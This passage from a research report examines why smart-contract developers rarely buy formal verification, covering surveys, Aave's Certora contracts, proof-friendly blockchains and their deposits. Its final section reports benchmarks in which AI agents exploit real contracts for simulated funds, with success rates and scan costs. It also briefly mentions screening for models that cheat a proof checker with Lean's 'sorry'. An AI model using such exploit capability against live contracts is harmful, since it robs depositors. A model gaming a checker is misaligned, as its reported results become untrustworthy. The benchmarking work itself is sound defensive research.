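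| Have you used the SMTChecker? | Share |
|---|---|
| Don't know what it is | 45% |
| Have not used it | 30% |
| Have tried it | 18% |
| Use it often | 7% |

The 7% is about 60 people. The SMTChecker is free, so price can't explain the low figure. Lack of awareness explains part of it, but among respondents who knew the tool, 45% had tried it and only 13% used it often. Most of those who tried it apparently didn't find it useful enough to keep using.

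These answers come from people who write Solidity, so they don't show how much of the code that holds most of the money is formally verified. Half of the respondents had at most two years' experience with the language, and 18% were students. A developer at Aave, which pays Certora for proofs, could truthfully report never having used the SMTChecker. The team published its raw data, so researchers could check whether experts use the tool more than beginners.

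In early 2023, Chaliasos and colleagues contacted developers at the 200 largest DeFi protocols and auditors who review such protocols for a survey. Of those who replied, 59% of the 27 developers and 48% of the 22 auditors used at least one tool for either formal verification or property-based fuzzing. The researchers did not separate the two, so these figures are only upper limits for formal verification. The sample is also small, so the true share among developers could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. Only one in ten of the developers contacted replied, and those who care about security tools were probably more likely to do so.

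For *Exploring Security Practices of Smart Contract Developers*, Sharma, Zhou and colleagues (2022) interviewed 29 Solidity developers in the summer of 2021, before the largest thefts. Ten of the developers had less than a year's experience. When asked about their priorities, 83% did not name security as a top one. About a third reported using testing or security tools, mostly test suites and scanners for known bug patterns. Because the sample was small and recruited largely through social media, it can show what reasons developers give but not how common each reason is.

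Larger samples of qualified people are hard to get. *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?* (2026) recruited participants through the paid survey site Prolific and kept only 150 of 347 completed responses after quality checks.

### Aave's contracts with Certora

Aave's token holders vote on its spending in public, so its contracts show what a large buyer of formal verification pays for. Certora's work for Aave became continuous in March 2022. In *Continuous Formal Verification* (2022), Certora argued that Aave's code kept changing and that ordinary audits could not keep up, citing the faulty update at Compound a few months earlier. More than 99% of the votes favoured the arrangement.

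| Period | Price | Main services |
|---|---|---|
| March–September 2022 | $1.7m | Formal verification, with a further $200,000 to pay outside rule writers |
| 2022–23 | $2.7m | Formal verification, better tools and training for outside researchers |
| 2023–24 | $1.5m | Formal verification, manual review, governance checks, help with incidents |
| 2024–25 | $1.7m | The same, plus a monitoring system at no charge |
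| 2025–26, existing versions | $0.24m | Governance checks and incident response |
| 2025–26, version 4 | $2.39m | Manual review, formal verification, fuzzing, monitoring |

If the 2025–26 contracts run in full, the fees total about $10.2 million, some of it in Aave's own token. Aave can afford this, since the two latest contracts together cost about 0.015% of its October 2026 deposits.

The price has changed with both the crypto market and the amount of work. Certora (2023) said it had cut its fee from $2.7 million to $1.5 million to reflect falling crypto prices and a smaller capacity for reviews. Aave's own developers would also write more of the rules from then on, and the fee does not include the cost of that work.

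The 2025–26 proposals are the only ones detailed enough to show what share of the money buys proofs. For version 4, Certora (2025) offered the equivalent of 4.5 full-time staff: two security researchers for manual and governance reviews, one formal verification engineer, and 1.5 people for monitoring and fuzzing. The list price is $780,000 a year for either a researcher or a verification engineer, and Aave gets a discount of about 32%. Dividing the fee evenly among the staff, and adding Certora's separate contract for existing versions, gives this estimate:

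| Service | Yearly cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Manual review of version 4 | $1.06m | 40% |
| Fuzzing and monitoring | $0.80m | 30% |
| Formal verification | $0.53m | 20% |
| Incident response and small fixes | $0.13m | 5% |
| Governance checks on existing versions | $0.11m | 4% |

The division is approximate, because a reviewer may also write rules for the prover and a verification engineer may find bugs by reading the code. Still, proofs have become a smaller part of the service. In late 2022, Certora (2022) promised that six staff would lead the writing of specifications, but three years later it assigned one verification engineer to version 4.

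In the break-even example, the hypothetical protocol paid $2.4 million a year for a proof, close to Certora's whole fee for version 4. If the fee were $530,000, even a payer who bears only 20% of the losses would come out slightly ahead, because the proof would save that payer $600,000 a year. However, this assumes one engineer could provide the same protection without the reviewers who work alongside them.

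By Certora's own count, rules written by its staff and outside researchers prevented one critical and two high-severity bugs in the first six months. That comes to about $630,000 per bug, including the fund for rule writers. Over the first 18 months, the company counted 28 "significant" bugs, or about $157,000 each, but that total includes bugs found by manual review. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of the bugs the other reviewers would have caught anyway.

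Governance checks test whether a proposed change matches its description. By October 2025 they had found 12 bugs in 369 proposals, and they take about a fifth of one person's time. Aave kept paying for these checks on its existing versions after it stopped routine proof work on them. It expected no further upgrades to that code, so there was little new to prove.

### Formal verification in the design of Aave's version 4

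Aave's token holders also approved a separate budget of up to $1.5 million for checking version 4 before release. Aave Labs' *[ARFC] Aave V4 Security Funding*, written by the company that develops the protocol, lists five items: formal verification, independent researchers, manual reviews by several firms, a set of invariants for fuzzing, and a public contest.

The first round of audits took 275 working days, according to Aave Labs. Certora supplied 80 of those, divided between proofs and manual review, so proofs took up at most 29% of the round. The contest drew more than 900 participants, who reported no critical or high-severity flaws. This is good evidence that the finished code was sound, but it doesn't show how much the proofs contributed, because so many methods were used on the same code.

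Aave Labs has since committed to letting formal verification shape the design of all its major protocols. Certora began work on version 4 in March 2025, while developers could still easily change the design, and its prover found problems before the code reached the auditors. Starting this early also keeps the delay from verification small. The months between the code's completion in July 2025 and the first audit reports in February 2026 went mainly to internal testing, audits and the contest.

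### How verification firms earn their money

Certora began by selling proofs and now sells a wider service. In 2022, it said it had a technical team of over 80 people and clients including Aave, Compound, Euler and MakerDAO. It has since released a free version of its prover, so Aave pays it mainly for skilled labour. It charges the same for an engineer who writes proofs as for a researcher who reads code, which suggests that customers don't pay a premium for proof itself.

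Runtime Verification's best-known proofs were separate projects for Ethereum's deposit contract, the Safe wallet and Uniswap. The company also sells ordinary audits. No public accounts show how much of either company's revenue comes from proofs.

CertiK is the best test of whether experts in proofs will build a business based on proofs. Ronghui Gu of Columbia University and Zhong Shao of Yale founded it in 2017, after designing an operating system with a machine-checked proof of correctness. CertiK now claims more than 5,500 clients and about 65% of the global market, based on 2024 statistics. DL News' *CertiK plans IPO as firm works to regain trust after numerous blunders* reports that investors have put $296 million into the company and that it has been criticized for auditing a platform linked to cybercriminals.

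Most of that growth probably came from ordinary audits. Gu told CoinDesk in February 2026 that protocol audits were and would remain CertiK's main source of revenue. CertiK markets its audits as built on formal verification, but elsewhere it says it proves properties of "selected" components. It doesn't publish how many of its clients received a proof. Its founders' research may have helped it win customers who bought no proof, in which case the market was rewarding a reputation for rigour rather than verified code.

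### Where demand concentrates

The known buyers among DeFi protocols are mostly large lenders. Compound has hired Certora as one of its two main security providers, and Morpho, Euler and MakerDAO have also commissioned proofs. This fits the prediction that protocols with large deposits would buy most proofs. There is less support for the prediction that buyers' code would seldom change. Morpho's core contract cannot be changed, but Aave bought formal verification because its code kept changing.

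Public contracts with bridge operators are harder to find, although the thefts from Ronin, Wormhole and Nomad would seem to make bridges natural customers. In one documented project, part of Certora's work for Aave, eleven outside participants wrote over 150 rules for a bridge between Aave and the Starknet blockchain and found one problem. Certora's staff found two more.

Demand has also grown for formal verification of zero-knowledge virtual machines, or zkVMs. A zero-knowledge proof is a short piece of cryptographic data showing that a computation followed its rules, so others can accept the result without repeating the work. It does not show that the code is correct. A zkVM produces these proofs for ordinary programs. If its rules are too loose, an attacker can make it certify a false result, such as a payment of money that doesn't exist. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (Kolozyan,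 Sorger and colleagues, 2026) points out that a flaw of this kind in the privacy currency Zcash stayed hidden for years and could have allowed counterfeiting.

Nethermind considers shared infrastructure like this the best market for proofs and has verified parts of several zkVMs. But Kolozyan and colleagues found no zkVM with a proof covering the whole system. Most existing proofs cover only the rules for individual instructions and leave out much of the surrounding cryptography.

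Some of this demand comes from grants. The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, coordinates a project to verify zkVMs, and CertiK received two research grants through a competition the foundation organised. Grants are to be expected for shared infrastructure, because its developers bear little of the loss from a flaw. Activity in this area therefore partly reflects the foundation's priorities rather than what customers will pay for.

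### Why most teams do not use proofs

Cost rules out extensive proofs for many teams. Sharma and colleagues put the usual price of an audit at $30,000 to $40,000. At Certora's 2025 list price of about $15,000 per person per week, $35,000 buys little more than two weeks of one engineer's time. Least Authority, a company that audits cryptographic software, explains in *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) that full proofs about deployed code rarely fit into an audit lasting a few weeks. Clients often lack a complete specification, so the auditors would first have to work out what the program should do.

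The necessary skills are also scarce. Oliveira (2025) analysed forum discussions and surveyed developers about languages with built-in support for proofs, and found that the main obstacles included steep learning curves and awkward tools (*What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?*). Kolozyan and colleagues surveyed 48people who build or audit zero-knowledge systems. Although this group has unusually strong technical skills, 57% of developers and 45% of auditors reported that security tools took a lot of effort to adopt. Both groups still requested automated formal verification more often than any other missing tool, so they seem to want proofs that take less work.

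Sharma and colleagues also gave their participants 25 minutes to review a short contract with two planted flaws. Only 28% found both. This supports using machine checks, but it also suggests that many developers would struggle to write a good specification. Practitioners disagree about who should write it. Of those Chaliasos and colleagues surveyed, 40% thought developers should write the properties, 20% thought auditors should, 29% thought both should, and the rest were unsure.

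When code changes, developers have to pay for verification again. Some zkVMs have several releases a year, and Kolozyan and colleagues found that several published proofs cover versions that are now obsolete. Developers can reduce this problem by rerunning an automatic prover after every change, as Aave does with Certora's rules. This is harder when a person has to guide the proof, because a small code change can break it, and an expert then has to repair it.

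Many teams also think fuzzing gives them most of the benefit for less money. Trail of Bits recommends formal verification only after a team has tested many invariants by fuzzing and knows which remaining ones need a proof. Its fuzzer reproduced Certora's findings in Dai and Compound, but Trail of Bits already knew which properties would fail. Two bugs are also too few to show how often a fuzzer misses something a prover would catch. Aave paid for both methods on version 4, which suggests a buyer with enough money sees them as complements.

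Finally, some developers expect other people to handle security. In interviews with Sharma and colleagues, developers who gave security a low priority said they had to launch quickly, had copied code that others had already checked, or expected an auditor to look at their code later. Uranium Finance's faulty copy of Uniswap shows the danger of relying on checks of the original.

Auditors may use formal methods without selling their clients a proof. Least Authority reports that AI tools are making formal methods more common in audits, but it uses the methods mainly to find bugs and to decide which code its staff should read closely. It avoids presenting the results as a guarantee because the models it checks are simplified. Counts of protocols that advertise formal verification would not include this kind of use.

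## Platform comparisons: languages built for proof against Solidity

Smart contracts are hard to prove correct partly because Solidity was not designed with proof in mind. Several rival blockchains chose languages that make proof easier, so comparing them with Ethereum is a rough natural experiment. If developers and depositors valued provable contracts enough, a good share of the money should have moved to these platforms, but they hold about 1% of it. However, the platforms also differ from Ethereum in age, speed, fees and funding, and hundreds of chains that run Solidity have attracted even less money.

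### What makes a language easier to prove

Some languages limit what a program can do. Pact, the language of the Kadena blockchain, has no unbounded loops or recursion, so every program finishes. Loops are hard to verify automatically because the number of passes can't always be determined in advance, and some provers check only the first few. The restriction may not hinder developers much, since Sergey, Kumar and Hobor (2018) point out in *Scilla* that transaction fees already rule out endless computation on a blockchain.

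Scilla, a language designed for contracts on the Zilliqa blockchain, prevents hidden callbacks. A Scilla contract consists of "transitions", each of which changes only the contract's own data and sends any messages or payments to other contracts at the end. The Scilla paper's example is a crowdfunding contract that refunds donors if the campaign fails. The refund transition checks that the donor is on the list, removes the donor and then sends the money. If the payment triggers code that requests a second refund, the request fails because the donor is no longer on the list. The DAO lost its money because it sent payments before updating its records.

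A prover can therefore examine each transition without considering what other people's code might do partway through. But a contract can't request a price from another contract and use the answer in the same transition. Sergey and colleagues proposed a way to resume the work once the answer arrives, but acknowledged that programmers might find this style difficult.

Move, the language of Aptos and Sui, treats assets as objects that a program cannot copy or lose. A simplified transfer function looks like this:

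```move
public fun transfer(from: &signer, to: address, amount: u64) {
    let coin = withdraw(from, amount);
    deposit(to, coin);
}
```

The compiler rejects the program if the programmer forgets the second line, because the coin would disappear, or if the programmer deposits the coin twice. The self-transfer bug from the earlier token example does not arise here, because the units leave the sender's balance before the deposit. But the compiler cannot check whether `amount` is the right number, which is why Move did not prevent the Cetus theft.

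Programs are also easier to verify when their language has a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each instruction does. Without one, the makers of each prover have to interpret the language themselves, and their tools may give conflicting results, as two provers did for the toy bank written in Solidity.

### Deposits by platform

A mid-2026 snapshot from CoinGecko's *Top Blockchains by Total Value Locked (TVL)* covers most of the platforms in one list:

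| Platform | Main contract language | TVL | Share of DeFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | Solidity | $41.1bn | 55.3% |
| Solana | Rust | $4.9bn | 6.6% |
| Sui | Move | $442m | 0.59% |
| Aptos | Move | $110m | 0.15% |
| Cardano | Aiken, Plutus | $72m | 0.10% |
| Tezos | Michelson | $21m | 0.03% |
| Etherlink | Solidity | $17m | 0.02% |

Zilliqa and Kadena are outside the top 100 chains, the smallest of which holds $1.3 million. Sui, Aptos, Cardano and Tezos together hold 0.9% of deposits, or 1.0% with Movement, another chain that uses Move. Chains that run the EVM or a close relative of it hold about 84%.

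### Tezos and Cardano

Tezos raised $232 million in 2017 and launched in 2018 with formal verification as one of its main selling points. Its contracts run in Michelson, a low-level language with strict types. A Michelson contract returns a list of payments and calls, which the blockchain carries out only after the contract has finished, much as in Scilla. Researchers have defined Michelson's behaviour in Coq, a program for writing machine-checked proofs.

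On November 29, 2026, Tezos had $18.45 million in total value locked, according to DefiLlama (2026), and a single protocol held 88% of it. Traders exchanged $683 worth of tokens on Tezos's decentralised exchanges that day.

Etherlink is a newer network built on Tezos that runs Solidity contracts. DefiLlama's *Etherlink* lists $14.8 million in TVL and about $91,000 in daily trading, more than 130 times the Tezos figure. Its biggest deposits are in the exchange Curve and in Morpho. Both run on dozens of other chains, so their developers could deploy existing code instead of rewriting it in Michelson. Even so, $14.8 million is very little for a chain that accepts Ethereum's contracts.

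Cardano added smart contracts in 2021. They originally used Plutus, which is based on Haskell, a language popular with researchers in formal methods. Cardano records money as separate sums, each with a script that controls who may spend it. A transaction uses up whole sums and creates new ones, as when someone pays with a banknote and gets change. The script can only approve or reject a transaction, so it cannot call another contract halfway through.

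This design causes trouble for busy applications. If many traders try to use the same sum at once, only one succeeds (Bartoletti, Benetollo and colleagues, 2025, *Smart contract languages*). Exchanges on Cardano usually get around this by collecting orders and processing them in batches. The problem on Ethereum is that users can't be sure what state a contract will be in when their transaction runs.

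In the non-profit Cardano Foundation's 2025 annual survey of Cardano developers, more than 75% of 109 respondents wrote contracts in Aiken (Benkort, 2025, *State of the Cardano Developer Ecosystem Survey*). The foundation supported Aiken, a simpler language, after developers named contract tools as their biggest problem. Respondents' main technical priorities were higher throughput and better documentation. None of the ten findings the foundation highlighted concerned formal verification.

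About 30% of the respondents worked for one of Cardano's three founding organisations, so the survey probably overstates commitment to the platform's original aims. This bias makes the preference for Aiken more striking. Cardano's deposits were still small in late November, at $44 million, according to DefiLlama's *Cardano* (2026).

### Zilliqa and Kadena

Sergey and colleagues expected most programmers to write in other languages, such as Solidity. They planned to translate that code into Scilla, prove properties there, and then compile the result. But when Zilliqa launched in 2019, developers had to learn Scilla.

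Zilliqa added the EVM in April 2023 so that developers could use Solidity (The Block, *Zilliqa joins other layer-1s in adding Ethereum Virtual Machine support on mainnet*, 2023). Zilliqa 2.0, released in 2025, built the EVM into the system, and Zilliqa says it has kept Scilla as a custom layer. The change did not revive the platform. DefiLlama shows less than $70,000 across all its remaining protocols and 337 transactions in a day.

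EOS, a blockchain whose developers wrote contracts in the general-purpose language C++, added the EVM in the same month as Zilliqa. It had raised about $4 billion, far more than any of the platforms designed for proof, but its TVL was only $35 million in mid-2026. A platform could therefore fail to attract deposits even if developers didn't have to learn a language designed for proof.

Kadena launched in 2019. Two former JPMorgan employees founded it to attract financial institutions, and its language, Pact, came with a prover. The total value locked on Kadena peaked at only $9 million, in March 2022, according to The Defiant's *KDA Plummets as Kadena Organization Shuts Down Operations*. At the time, the market valued all of its tokens, including those not yet issued, at $6.5 billion. Investors were betting on the platform's future, since hardly anyone was using its contracts.

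The company behind Kadena closed in October 2025, citing market conditions (The Block's *Kadena winds down operations, KDA token drops 60%* (2025)). rekt.news' *Sell The News*, a hostile article by an anonymous writer, says that Kadena promised $150 million in grants, with only one identifiable recipient, who got $400,000. Part of the last grant programme was for bringing the EVM to Kadena, which, like Tezos and Zilliqa, had decided that it needed Solidity developers.

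### Aptos and Sui

Engineers at Facebook created Move for a digital currency the company later abandoned, and some of them then founded Aptos and the company behind Sui. Aptos launched in 2022 and Sui in 2023. Both have provers, and both have kept Move rather than switch to Solidity, which makes them the best evidence that a language designed with proof in mind can win users.

Sui's TVL reached a record $2.6 billion in October 2025, up 160% in a year (Jaupi, in *Sui TVL Hits Record $2.6 Billion Amid DeFi Growth*). This was about five months after the $223 million theft from Cetus, then one of Sui's main exchanges, so depositors evidently did not abandon the platform over one protocol's failure. By November 25, 2026, Sui's TVL had fallen 86% to $358 million, partly because token prices fell (DefiLlama, 2026).

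TVL understates how much Aptos is used. DefiLlama's *Aptos* gives a TVL of only $37 million but also lists $944 million in stablecoins and $672 million in real-world assets, tokens that represent things such as bonds or fund shares. The companies that issue these tokens are the kind of informed customer who might care about provable code. But they may have chosen Aptos for its low fees or a commercial deal, and the totals don't show why they chose it.

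Aave's experience on Aptos shows that a proof-friendly platform adds little by itself. Aave is a famous lender that has spent millions on verification, and it rewrote its protocol for Aptos in Move, a language that makes verification easier. Yet this version holds about $183,000, compared with around $17.6 billion for Aave as a whole.

### Audit findings and developer numbers

Deposits depend heavily on token prices, so the amount of code people write and review is a useful additional measure. In Beyer's audit data, EVM contracts produced 79% to 84% of findings each year from 2022 to early 2026. Move's share was about 1% from 2023 to 2025 and 4% in the first quarter of 2026. That quarter contained roughly as many Move findings as all of 2025.

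These shares are close to the shares of deposits, which suggests that the EVM's lead is not just a product of how trackers calculate TVL. But they measure activity imperfectly. If Move prevents common mistakes, an audit of Move code should produce fewer findings, so a low share could partly reflect safer code. The data also cover only firms that publish their reports.

Developer numbers are harder to compare. Electric Capital, an investment firm, counts developers from their public code. Digital Money Box's *Ethereum Dominates 2025 Developer Landscape with Over 16K New Builders* cites the firm's 2025 figures of 31,869 active developers for Ethereum and 17,708 for Solana. For Cardano, Benkort cites a 2024 count by the firm of 672, including 276 who worked full time. But the Cardano figure covers a single month, while the Ethereum figure must cover a longer period, because it exceeds the monthly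 total of about 23,600 that Coinlive reports for the whole industry in 2024.

Cardano had 2.8% of the industry's developers by that monthly total but only 0.1% of deposits, though its founding organisations pay a good number of those developers.

### Vyper's decline on Ethereum

Comparisons between blockchains mix the effect of the language with the effects of other platform differences. Vyper avoids much of this problem because it runs on the EVM, like Solidity, so depositors use the same wallets and pay for transactions in the same way. Vyper leaves out complicated features to make contracts easier to read and audit. Its designers aimed for readable code more than for machine-checked proof, so comparing it with Solidity tests demand for safety in general.

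Blockworks' *From promise to niche* gives its share of all DeFi deposits:

| Date | Vyper's share |
|---|---|
| August 2020 | 30% |
| Early 2022 | 13.8% |
| Start of 2023 | 7.6% |
| Start of 2024 | 2.2% |
| Late 2024 | About 1% |

In July 2023, attackers exploited a bug in Vyper's compiler and took about $70 million, mainly from pools on Curve. Several functions in the pools were supposed to share one lock to prevent reentrancy, but three versions of the compiler gave each function its own. An attacker could start in one function and re-enter through another. The source code was correct, so a proof about it would have missed the bug.

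About three-quarters of the fall in Vyper's share, measured in percentage points, came before 2023, so the bug cannot have caused most of it. The bug may still have done serious damage, since Vyper lost 71% of its remaining share during 2023, compared with 45% during 2022.

Curve explains much of the decline. Blockworks reports that Vyper's share rose and fell with Curve's deposits, and *Programming Languages Securing Ethereum's Value* (Lehmann, 2026) found that a few Curve pools still hold most of the money in Vyper contracts. The 30% share in 2020 therefore reflected one exchange's success more than a general preference for Vyper. Depositors who left Curve were probably looking for better returns, and few would have known which language its developers used.

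Vyper's history also shows that a safer language can carry its own risk if few people use it. Blockworks reported that Vyper's development team was short of money. The compiler bug had existed for about two years before the theft, and more users and better-funded maintainers might have found it sooner.

### First-mover advantage

Ethereum launched in 2015, before any platform designed for proof, so network effects are an obvious explanation for its lead. But a later platform could still grow. Solana launched in 2020, about two years after Tezos, with a different language from Ethereum's and no emphasis on proof, and it now has more than 200 times as much in deposits as Tezos.

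Solana grew because it offered fast, cheap transactions, which suited traders. In 2024, it attracted more new developers than Ethereum, helped by a boom in joke currencies called memecoins (The Block's *Solana surpasses Ethereum as fastest growing crypto ecosystem*). Users notice speed and low fees on every transaction, but they notice the benefit of a safer language only if they compare thefts across platforms. Small platforms attract too few attackers for that comparison to mean much.

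The first-mover advantage seems to belong to the EVM more than to Ethereum. Ethereum's share of deposits fell from 63.5% at the start of 2025 to about 54% in May 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum loses 10% of its DeFi market share* (2026), while chains compatible with it kept most of the market. Base, an EVM chain run by Coinbase, opened to the public in August 2023, three months after Sui, and by mid-2026 it held ten times as much in deposits as Sui. Base could use existing Solidity contracts and tools, but it could also draw on Coinbase's customers, so compatibility explains only part of its lead.

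Compatibility doesn't guarantee success either. On November 13, 2026, the three largest chains held 77% of the $66.1 billion deposited across all 374 EVM chains, according to DefiLlama's *EVM chain rankings by TVL* (2026), and most of the others held very little. With their late November deposits, Sui would rank 14th on that list, Cardano 26th and Tezos 35th, all within the top tenth.

Most new blockchains fail, whatever language they use, which weakens the case that the market punished these platforms for their emphasis on proof. The comparison favors Tezos and Aptos, which raised hundreds of millions of dollars, while many of the 374 chains cost little to launch. A fairer test would compare platforms that launched in the same year with similar funding, but too few platforms were designed for proof for the result to be reliable.

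### Weak demand for safety

The market studies found that depositors leave quickly after a theft, which suggests that low deposits on these platforms don't simply reflect indifference to safety. To choose a safer platform in advance, depositors have to know that its contracts are safer, and the Cetus theft showed that the language alone doesn't establish that.

Depositors who wanted proofs could also get some without leaving Ethereum, from protocols such as Aave and Morpho. The small share held by platforms designed for proof therefore shows weak demand for a complete change of language and platform, but does not measure demand for proof itself.

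Moving from Ethereum to Tezos, Zilliqa or Kadena meant that developers had to rewrite their contracts, find new auditors, and give up Ethereum's libraries and deposits. Easier proofs were not enough to justify the move, and most teams had no plans to write proofs anyway.

### Bringing proof to Solidity

Adding proof tools to Solidity has reached far more money than asking developers to move to languages built for proof. Aave and Morpho held about $29 billion in October 2026, and both have machine-checked proofs of some properties. That is roughly 45 times the mid-2026 deposits on Sui, Aptos, Cardano and Tezos combined, where much of the code may have no proof. The comparison favours Solidity because a few large lenders dominate it. Most Solidity developers don't use a prover, as their answers about the free SMTChecker showed.

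Safer defaults have spread much further. Lehmann found that most of the top 1,000 Ethereum contracts use Solidity 0.8, which has built-in overflow checks. Developers got this protection by upgrading their compiler, without learning to write specifications. But even a free improvement to the language takes years to reach existing deposits. A disproportionate share of the money is still in version 0.6 contracts, including Ethereum's deposit contract, because users have not moved to replacements.

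Solidity allows callbacks and other behaviour that make programs hard to verify. Scilla and Move rule this behaviour out, but developers of Solidity provers still have to model it. Nobody appears to have measured how much verification work a language built for proof would save on a typical protocol.

An experiment could measure how much verification work a language built for proof saves. Bartoletti and colleagues have already written a set of common contracts in six languages, including Solidity, Move and Aiken. Verification teams could try to prove the same properties in each language, recording their hours and how many planted faults their proofs exposed. If Move cut the work by 10%, few protocols would have reason to leave Ethereum for it, but if it cut the work by 90%, a large lender that pays for new proofs every year might save enough to justify rewriting its contracts.

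## Experiments with AI: the falling cost of attack and of proof

AI could reduce the work of proving a contract correct far more than a change of language would. It also makes attacks cheaper. Both trends make formal verification more worth buying, so what developers bought up to 2025 may be a poor guide to what they will buy next.

### Simulated thefts

SCONE-bench tests whether AI can steal from smart contracts. Xiao, Killian and colleagues built it in a research project with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. They collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025 and had AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and act on the results, try to exploit them again. Each agent worked on a private copy of the blockchain, so no real money was at risk. It received the contract's source code and had an hour to write a program that left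 it with more money than it started with.

With up to eight attempts per contract, ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. Accounts of many of the real thefts from these contracts were public before the models were trained, so the models may have remembered some of the attacks. A separate analysis therefore covered only the 34 contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them, for up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that money, and the other 17 yielded an average of about $22,000 each.

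All of these contracts had a flaw that someone had already exploited. To see what an attacker would earn from contracts with no known flaws, the team ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recently launched token contracts. The scan cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. It found two exploitable flaws worth $3,694 in total, for an average profit of $109 per flaw before labor costs. A real attacker exploited one of them four days later and took about $1,000.

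That profit is tiny, but it depends heavily on the price of the scan. Over four generations of Claude, released within about six months, the amount of text a model had to process for a successful exploit fell by roughly two-thirds. If the same scan cost a third as much, the profit would rise from $218 to about $2,500. Few skilled people would spend a day examining a contract that holds a few thousand dollars, which may be one reason attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of the flagged contracts in the study that Beyer cites. An attacker can examine all such contracts with a model because each scan costs only about a dollar.

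*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 12 contracts whose exploits became public after January 1, 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release partly because of its hacking ability, exploited all 12 and took $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million. The 12 included Truebit, the old contract with the integer overflow. Only Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 exploited it.

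Xiao and colleagues estimated that the amount stolen in simulated attacks doubled every 1.3 months during 2025. Cheng and colleagues put the doubling time at 0.7 months for Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5. The second estimate rests on only 12 contracts, so one or two large thefts can change it a lot. A model that has already exploited all 12 also has little room to improve on them.

### EVMbench and its critics

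EVMbench, which OpenAI released with the crypto investment firm Paradigm in February 2026, tests whether AI agents can find, exploit and repair 117 serious smart contract flaws drawn from 40 audits. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploitation, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. Agents did worse at the defender's tasks of finding and repairing flaws. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that, on a slightly larger version of the test, the best agents found 45.6% of the flaws and repaired 41.5%.

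The auditing company OpenZeppelin (2026) found that at least four of the flaws labelled "high severity" could not be exploited in practice. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, pointed out that about 36 of the 40 audited projects dated from before August 2025, so the answers might have been in the models' training data. They collected 22 real thefts that happened after mid-February 2026, by which time every model they tested had been released. The best agent found 65% of the flaws. But when five agents each had six hours to exploit each contract, none of the 110 attempts made a profit.

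Peng and colleagues tested Opus 4.6, whose predecessor, Opus 4.5, had exploited 13 of 20 contracts in SCONE-bench, so older models can't explain the score of zero. The difference in set-up probably matters more. Agents in SCONE-bench began with a million units of the blockchain's currency and had eight attempts, while those in the later test had to gather the tokens for the attack themselves. The 22 thefts may also have been harder to reproduce.

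A criminal can also help the agent. In EVMbench's experiments, hints from a person raised one agent's exploitation score from 65.2% to 95.7%. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) likewise gave agents the faulty function and the type of flaw. It covers 541 real incidents and uses 200 of them to test exploitation.

| Test | Conditions | Best exploitation result |
|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, thefts after June 1, 2025 | 20 contracts, eight attempts, ample starting funds | 65% of contracts |
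| SCONE-bench, 2026 update | 12 contracts, eight attempts | 100% of contracts |
| EVMbench | Flaws from audits, on a newly created local blockchain | 71.0% score |
| Peng and colleagues | 22 contracts, no hints | 0% of attempts |
| CyberChainBench | 200 contracts, faulty function and flaw type given | 43.7% of the original attackers' profit, on average |

The best agent in CyberChainBench, which used GPT-5.5, took $57.4 million in simulated funds at a cost of $2.39 per contract. It was less successful at repairs. Its patches stopped the original attack in 47.9% of cases, but only 23.4% both stopped the attack and kept ordinary users' past transactions working. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches stopped 98.9% of the attacks but kept the contract working in only 1.1% of cases. A specification that only lists forbidden outcomes would accept even a contract that refuses every request.

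### AI and the thefts of spring 2026

DeFi lost a lot of money in the spring when these results appeared, but most of the losses came from the off-chain attacks on Kelp DAO and Drift Protocol. The benchmarks don't test such attacks, so losses from contract bugs are a better place to look for an effect of AI.

By Hacken's count, contract bugs cost $88 million in the second quarter of 2026, less than the 2025 average of $128 million per quarter. But the thefts from Cetus and Balancer make up most of the 2025 figure. Without them, the 2025 average drops to about $40 million per quarter, less than half the losses in the second quarter of 2026. Whether losses rose or fell therefore depends on whether those two thefts are included.

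People who are alarmed mainly cite how fast AI models are improving. Cheng and colleagues expected in May 2026 that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, and that developing exploits would then take far less expertise. Xiao and colleagues wrote that AI agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025 without help. That claim holds at most for attacks on code, because their sample left out attacks that used stolen keys or deceived staff.

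Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports sceptics' argument that the release of GPT-5.5 led to no catastrophe, even though the model matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. This is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but safeguards on public models and quicker repairs by defenders could also explain why no catastrophe followed.

Attackers seldom reveal their tools, so records of thefts can't show directly how many involved AI. A growing share of thefts from small, old or obscure contracts would be an indirect sign of AI use, because cheap scanning makes those contracts worth attacking.

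### AI that writes code with proofs

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues that proofs suit language models unusually well. A false step in a model's essay may fool the reader, but a proof checker rejects any false step in a proof, and the model can try again. Proofs have traditionally taken a lot of labor. Kleppmann cites an operating system core whose proof took about half a person-day per line of code.

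*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of this work AI could do. In vericoding, a model is given a formal specification and writes both the program and the proof. A checker tests each attempt and returns any error messages, and the model usually gets up to five attempts. The researchers also screened for cheating, such as the use of Lean's `sorry` command, which makes the checker accept a step without proof.

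The published benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, and the experiments used 10,868 of them. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust (with a prover called Verus) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, while Lean generally needs a more explicit proof, which helps explain the gap. The tasks also differ, since about 63% of the Lean tasks come from a collection that the other two languages lack, and some of these require several functions that work together.

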